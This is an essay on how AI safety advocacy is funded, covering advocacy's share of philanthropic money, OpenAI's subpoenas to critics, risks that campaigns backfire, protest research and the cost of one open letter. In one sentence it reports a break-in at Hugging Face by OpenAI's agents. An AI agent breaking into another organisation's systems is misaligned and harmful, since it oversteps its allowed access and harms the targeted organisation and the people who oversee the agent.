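| $2.879 billion | Weiss-Blatt | Giving to the whole field of AI risk |
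| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose Project | Claimed spending so far, probably including other causes |
| $37.8 billion | Bull Moose Project | Pledges, apparently those of Anthropic's co-founders |

Weiss-Blatt is right, though, that a few rich people pay for most of this field, and the groups would be healthier if that changed. The concentration of funding isn't really in doubt, although Open Philanthropy disputed her account when Fortune asked. The groups also aren't always open about who funds them, as ControlAI and Public First Action show.

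To show that donors manufactured public distrust, Sacks would also have to show that people would otherwise have trusted AI. Even if FLI had spent its whole 2025 marketing budget in the United States, it would have spent less than two cents per American. Voters also turned against data centres in 2026, though most AI safety groups hardly campaign on them. It seems more likely that the public was already uneasy about AI than that the groups caused the unease.

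The sums have grown since Sacks wrote in 2025, so the argument that safety donors are buying influence is stronger now. But it applies at least as well to his own side. Nathan Leamer, who complained in the same New York Post article about the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism", runs Build American AI, the part of Leading the Future's network that does not disclose its donors.

The attack on Anthropic came from people whose funders had invested in the company. That is hard to explain if donors control the message, as calling the groups a front also implies.

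### OpenAI's subpoenas

During its legal fight with Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out who was funding its critics by sending subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to several non-profits, including Encode, The Midas Project and FLI. It said it wanted to know whether Musk, who owns a competing AI company, was behind the opposition to its plans to restructure.

OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, because he had paid for FLI's first grants and Encode had filed a brief supporting his side of the case. But the demands covered much more than whether he had given money. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston said that OpenAI wanted The Midas Project's records on its funding and its contacts with journalists and congressional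 offices. Encode and The Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

The groups said that the subpoenas took up time, required legal help and could frighten other critics. Johnston also said that The Midas Project had trouble getting insurance afterwards. These burdens are greatest for small organisations. The Midas Project's entire funds in late 2024 would have paid for about 100 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour, an amount that would be negligible for OpenAI.

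Publishing a full list of donors would have answered OpenAI's question about Musk more easily, and it's a good idea for other reasons. But it wouldn't have protected Calvin's messages, and some donors might stop giving if their names could end up in a lawsuit between two billionaires.

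## Is advocacy short of money, and does more money help it?

Advocacy probably received about a tenth of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025. Few funders list their grants, so the share could be as low as 4% or as high as 20%. People who know the field well disagree about whether that is too little, and some think more money for campaigns would do harm.

### How big advocacy's share is

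The answer depends first on what counts as advocacy. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, groups that mainly campaign, lobby or monitor companies got $5.9 million (17%). Including policy think tanks raises the total to about $8.9 million (26%).

Coefficient Giving contributes far more to the total, but its figures are harder to split. Its AI policy team directed more than $140 million to research, training and advocacy in 2025. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, estimated from LinkedIn data that three people research AI governance for every one who advocates, according to Michael Dickens, a donor who reviewed the field in 2025. If Coefficient's money was divided in the same ratio, a quarter of it went to advocacy. But the estimate covers the whole field, and Coefficient may favour research more than other funders do.

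The remaining funders gave roughly $122 million, mostly without publishing what the money paid for. Manifund's regrantors do publish a list of their grants, and less than 1% of their money clearly went to campaigning. The Survival and Flourishing Fund probably gave one of the highest shares to campaigning among these funders.

| Source of money in 2025 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's policy team ($140 million) | 10%: $14 million | 25%: $35 million | 50%: $70 million |
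| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $5.9 million | $5.9 million | $8.9 million |
| Other funders ($122 million) | 1%: $1.2 million | 10%: $12.2 million | 26%: $31.7 million |
| Total for advocacy | $21 million | $53 million | $111 million |
| Share of $566 million | 4% | 9% | 20% |

The table assumes that the rest of Coefficient's AI money paid for research and training. It also leaves out the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which spent $46.2 million in 2025 and isn't part of the $566 million. Including FLI would leave the middle estimate just under 10% if only its $5.8 million of marketing counts as advocacy, and raise it to about 16% if all its spending does.

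The executive summary of Dickens's review gives a similar figure. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that commissioned the review, wrote the summary, which puts funding for "implementation" (mainly advocacy and communication) at less than 10% of research funding. Rethink Priorities describes this as a quick estimate, and Dickens writes that he made no serious attempt to measure the split, so the figure only weakly supports the middle estimate.

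All of these figures are for 2025. By mid-October 2026, safety groups and donors had spent $48 million on elections alone, nearly as much as the middle estimate for all advocacy grants in 2025. Very little of that money reached groups that organise volunteers or protests.

### The argument that a tenth is too little

Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and identified 77 organisations. He mainly argues that research reduces risk only when a government or company acts on it, and somebody has to persuade them to act. He also thinks research would be a better fit if AI were developing more slowly. Ideally, experts would spend 10 to 20 years working out how to govern AI and then campaign for what they agreed on. But he cites forecasts that give a 25–75% chance of AI transforming society within five to ten years, so the experts' agreement could easily come too late.

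He thinks new laws are more achievable than they look, because AI regulation is popular and California's SB 1047 failed only when the governor vetoed it. Of his four favourite projects, two concern animals and the other two are briefing policymakers about extinction and writing laws to prevent it.

Dickens never compared the best advocacy groups with the best research groups, a large gap in the review that he acknowledges. He chose to focus on advocacy and animal welfare before listing any projects, partly because other people already look for neglected research. He had also spent only three months on the review, had no background in policy, and had already given money to both PauseAI and PauseAI US.

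Still, one can argue for funding neglected work without a full comparison. Suppose that each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good. The good done by an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the field's existing budget. Under the middle estimate, advocacy had $53 million and everything else had $513 million, so the next dollar would do nearly ten times as much good in advocacy, if a doubling is equally valuable in both. The low estimate gives a ratio of about 26, and the high estimate about 4.

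Under the middle estimate, though not the high one, a donor could therefore think doubling advocacy is worth only a fifth as much as doubling research and still prefer to fund advocacy. But this assumes that advocacy does some good. If the next campaign makes a safety law less likely, a small budget is no reason to give advocacy more money. The dispute over whether advocacy backfires therefore matters more than the uncertainty over whether its share is 4% or 20%.

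Vael Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded area in AI safety, given how urgent it is and how much it could achieve. Groups that are always short of money can develop a "scarcity mindset" and fail to act when they might have done something ambitious. Gates thinks there is little time to slow AI down and would like money to arrive within weeks.

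Gates has an interest in the outcome, having founded one of these groups, Humans in Control, in January 2026. Most of the post consists of the groups' own descriptions of themselves, which nobody checked independently. Still, the point about timidity is plausible. PauseAI spent part of 2026 preparing a plan to go back to relying on volunteers if its money ran out. A large donation then extended its expected funding by two months, but it would be hard to hire a campaign director with so little funding ahead.

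But boldness can be just as dangerous, as the Center for AI Policy's rapid hiring showed. With a bigger budget, it might only have hired fifteen people instead of ten. A small group can take risks when it has money it doesn't have to spend at once, so Gates's argument is a better case for grants that build reserves than for larger annual budgets.

### Where the shortage is, if there is one

In the autumn of 2026, by contrast, Scott Alexander told donors in *Open Thread 451*, the weekly discussion post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that billionaires "have most of the obvious things covered". He made an exception for partisan organisations and candidates, some of which can't take certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors.

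Both he and Gates may be right, because some groups are shorter of money than others. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the better-funded groups in Washington, told Dickens that its political committee depends on small donors because the law caps what each person may give. A think tank backed by two large foundations doesn't depend on small donors. Protest groups can legally take foundation money, but few foundations offer them any.

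Donors' preferences also create funding gaps. In December 2024, Todd pointed out in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. Those think tanks had to look for other funders, however good their work was.

Advocacy lacks some things besides money. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want companies to develop AI more carefully, but that most people don't yet consider the issue extremely important. Its first suggestion is to talk candidly to friends, family and colleagues, which costs nothing.

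PauseAI's leaders reply that volunteers still need paid organisers. They say newcomers are arriving faster than the network as a whole can take them in, although some national groups have room. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would let it build a large and effective movement in under two years, but nobody has tested a claim like that.

Humans in Control (2026) will provide some evidence on whether more money helps. Its paid staff train volunteers to recruit and lead their own teams, mostly in states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries. The group says the important question is whether these teams keep going without close direction from staff, and that it is too early to tell. If they do, one salary could support a lot of campaigning, but otherwise the group will have to keep paying for any growth.

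### How campaigns could make things worse

The most serious objection to funding more advocacy is that it could turn AI safety into a party issue. A safety law needs 60 votes in the US Senate, which usually means votes from both parties. After the 2026 midterms, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* observed that the newly elected officials who favour strong measures such as a pause tend to come from the progressive wing. If voters come to see a pause as a left-wing cause, a Republican who privately agrees with it has a reason to vote against it. That association could be hard to reverse, and a well-funded campaign would create it sooner.

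Campaigners may also discredit people who work more quietly. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. OpenAI had earlier locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had allegedly made. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, and that both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

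Posting on a public server doesn't make someone a group's representative, and 34 messages in two years is not many, but a legislator's adviser may not look into it that closely. An open movement has less control than a think tank over who takes part.

A commenter on PauseAI's 2026 fundraising appeal passed on an argument from a private group chat that campaigners who create a lot of political will, but aren't skilled politicians, will lose control of it to people who are. The commenter's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect Americans from the railroads' power but may have ended up helping the railroads suppress competition. AI companies could do something similar by setting up a sham safety body, winning an exemption for their own "safety research" and using the new rules to stop everyone else.

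Some drift away from extinction is already visible. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI, but he says the group keeps its message to politicians focused on extinction. By contrast, a supporter who attended PauseAI's London march in February 2026 complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. PauseAI wrote that in the discussion afterwards, people worried about present-day harms came round to the idea of a pause, but the supporter said they saw nobody change their mind.

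A safety group could also spend its money on a campaign against data centres and win the vote without making a catastrophe any less likely. The voters who rejected data centres in November worried mostly about noise, bills and the local environment. Blocking a data centre in one state may just move it to another, as the Center for AI Safety points out, and AI can also improve through better algorithms.

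The last objection concerns particular people. PauseAI and PauseAI US split acrimoniously in 2026. Alexander takes PauseAI's side and calls the American group "hostile and annoying", though he still lists joining it as an option. An AI policy advocate whom Holly Elmore had targeted in her posts commented under the appeal that he would never personally give to PauseAI US while she was there, or to PauseAI while it shared the name. He accused her of cruel personal attacks on people who should be allies, including some of the field's most effective lobbyists.

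A PauseAI US employee replied that the group's top priority was arranging for volunteers to meet congressional staff, and that it is fair to tell people that working for an AI company is wrong. Another reader, who wanted a group that Anthropic's money wouldn't soon reach, went through Elmore's posts, liked many of them, and thought PauseAI US might be a good choice. The same behaviour can therefore put off one donor and attract another, but it does harm if it stops groups from working together in Congress.

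### How advocates answer

Dickens accepts that advocacy can backfire and thinks it already has, because years of talk about how important AI would be encouraged people to build it. But he argues that nobody can pass a law without asking for one, so campaigners have to take the risk at some point. He thinks waiting makes sense only if a later campaign would be less likely to backfire, and he rarely hears opponents of advocacy argue that. He remains uneasy because some people he respects believe that advocacy backfires by default, and he doesn't understand why they believe this.

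Several readers of the PauseAI appeal gave a similar answer to the takeover argument, saying that rules captured by AI companies might still slow the race and so wouldn't obviously be worse than no rules. The commenter who raised the argument didn't think it was a good reason not to campaign for a halt, but warned that a bad outcome could entrench the leading companies or leave China alone in the lead. PauseAI's leaders say they can reduce the danger with a clear demand, well-trained members and the power to stop a local group that goes astray from using the name. Those measures apply only to PauseAI's own conduct, so they don't control what legislators do with the public anger it helps to organise.

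The quieter approach has also had serious setbacks. Transformer credits insiders with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Donald Trump has since rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. PauseAI argues that a change without public support is easy to undo. That is a good argument for some public campaign, but it doesn't show that any particular group should run it.

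The polarisation objection seems the strongest of the four, because a group can't fix it by managing itself better. So far the public hasn't split as sharply as the politicians. David Shor, a Democratic pollster, found that large majorities of both parties favoured immediate government action on AI, even after a reminder of the risk from China. Campaigners therefore still have time to recruit Republicans, which is a reason to fund groups that can do so.

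### Leicht's warning about a flood of money

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht worries less about how much money advocacy gets than about how few groups are ready to receive it. Employees of AI companies are becoming rich as their companies go public, and many of them want to influence American policy. Leicht counts only a handful of organisations in Washington that could use the money, and he expects a backlash if all of it goes to them.

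He argues that a small cluster of similar groups is easy to attack because opponents can name it, raise money against it and run adverts about it. They can often derail an expensive campaign for a fraction of its cost. His example is the costly primary fight over Alex Bores in New York, which the favourite won anyway. He thinks candidates are learning from such fights to avoid the subject of AI altogether.

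Critics have begun attacking the donors. The Bull Moose Project's report, which Pixel Envy discusses, describes a "tight network of donors" and claims that 99.8% of the candidates they funded were Democrats. That description is simple enough to use in an advert, whether or not it is accurate.

Leicht also thinks that a few dominant groups limit which ideas are considered. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill of nearly 300 pages. It would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran adverts against Trahan, one of which ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht doubts that the bill would have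 passed, but he worries that the adverts will discourage other politicians from proposing compromises.

He says he liked the draft. Someone who thought it was a bad deal would look at the same adverts and conclude that the safety movement was doing its job. But he also makes a broader point, which doesn't depend on the bill, that the whole movement suffers if one network makes most of the decisions and its strategy is wrong.

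He would rather see many separate groups with different politics compete for support. He argues that donors should announce what they want to fund before they can sell their shares, and that established foundations should start new groups now, because a good reputation in Washington takes years to build. Experienced political operatives are scarce, and those worth hiring won't let donors dictate their tactics. He thinks donors should accept that in order to hire them.

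One weakness in Leicht's account of the backlash is that safety groups could have stayed small and still faced a well-funded opponent in Leading the Future, the industry's network. Having more groups also makes it more likely that one will embarrass the others, as the two PauseAI organisations have found.

His advice fits well with Gates's, since neither wants all the new money to go to the groups that already have the most. A donor who followed both would look for a grassroots group that conservatives might join and fund it well before the next election.

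### What studies of protest have found

The best evidence that protest works comes from other movements. Rain keeps people away from a rally but has little other effect on their politics, so researchers can estimate a rally's effect by comparing places where it rained with similar places that stayed dry. Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott used this method in 2013 to study the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Places with good weather had larger rallies, and more of their residents voted Republican the next year. Each extra protester produced well over one extra Republican vote.

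Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5–7.9%, according to an estimate that uses rainfall. The second finding is more worrying for AI safety groups, because a few violent supporters could undo the work of many peaceful ones.

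Nonviolent disruptive protest has more mixed results. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted a major motorway for a week in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose by two to three percentage points, and rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. This suggests that radical campaigners can help moderate ones, but the survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protest.

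Dickens reviewed research of this kind in 2025 and became fairly confident that peaceful protests help, but he found good evidence only for nationwide protests. The Tea Party rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people, while PauseAI's London march, which the group calls the largest AI safety protest up to that point, drew 300. A march that size can't move a national poll, so its value has to come from press coverage, new recruits or the few politicians who notice it.

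Dickens also reasons that if protests don't backfire, milder forms of advocacy probably don't either, though he admits he has no direct evidence for this. A clumsy briefing could annoy a committee chair whose support is crucial, and studies of voters would not detect that.

### What has changed minds about AI

Public attention to AI rose as much in one week of 2026 as in the whole previous year, according to Shor's polling in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The jump followed a widely shared resignation and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, neither of which advocacy groups caused. Even after the jump, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime.

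But campaigners may have affected what happened next. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, had become worried about extinction after reading the book that MIRI's leaders published in 2025, and Mowshowitz thinks this helped prepare him and others to respond. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but when he went to Washington after the resignation to meet one representative, about six came in with questions. They knew to ask him, although the book hadn't caused their sudden interest.

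This is roughly PauseAI's own theory, that a movement has to exist before the crisis that makes it useful. It implies that money spent in a quiet year can look wasted until a crisis comes. Any group could also use the theory to excuse having little to show, so donors should still look for signs that a group is preparing, such as trained volunteers who stay for more than a few months.

Small contacts with politicians seem to matter more than the effort involved would suggest. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician, whose staff replied that no constituent had ever raised AI. In Tasmania, an MP offered a meeting in response to a single letter from a volunteer. Supporters chose to tell these stories, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that many offices hear from almost nobody about AI.

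Counts of meetings and signatures can't show how much difference a group has made. Some of the 125 British lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement were probably worried about AI already and would have signed any sensible one. The news may have persuaded others. Signing also requires very little of a politician, so even a lawmaker the group did persuade may never vote differently.

### What one success might cost

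PauseAI UK's open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shows how much these doubts matter. The letter was about the company's safety testing, and 60 policymakers signed it. Time magazine's coverage revealed that Google hadn't let the UK's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

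PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year. The table shows a guess at how much of that was spent on the letter, divided by what the letter achieved under three sets of assumptions.

| | Favourable | Middle | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the letter | £10,000 (a tenth of a year's budget) | £25,000 (a quarter) | £150,000 (all of it, plus £50,000 of unpaid work) |
| Signers whom the group persuaded | 60 | 30 | 6 |
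| Cost per policymaker persuaded | £167 | £833 | £25,000 |
| Chance that the letter changed Google's decision | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Expected cost of changing one such decision | £20,000 | £250,000 | £15 million |

The cost of persuading a policymaker varies 150-fold across the columns, and the cost of changing Google's decision varies 750-fold, although every column describes the same letter and the same 60 signatures. The sceptical column probably overstates the costs, since a single letter is unlikely to have taken a whole year's budget. But nobody outside Google knows whether the letter influenced the company, and Google may have planned to give the institute access anyway. Early access is also just a step towards safety, because the institute still has to find a problem and Google has to fix it.

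Better accounts would narrow the first row but wouldn't help much with the others. A group that briefs legislators could learn more by choosing at random whom to approach first. Suppose it picks 200 members of Parliament and briefs a random half in the spring and the rest in the autumn. If 20 of the briefed members and 5 of the others have signed its statement by the summer, the briefings account for about 15 of the 20 signatures. Members talk to each other, so the true effect could be somewhat larger. For a group that plans to meet all 200 anyway, the main drawback is a few months' delay for half of them.
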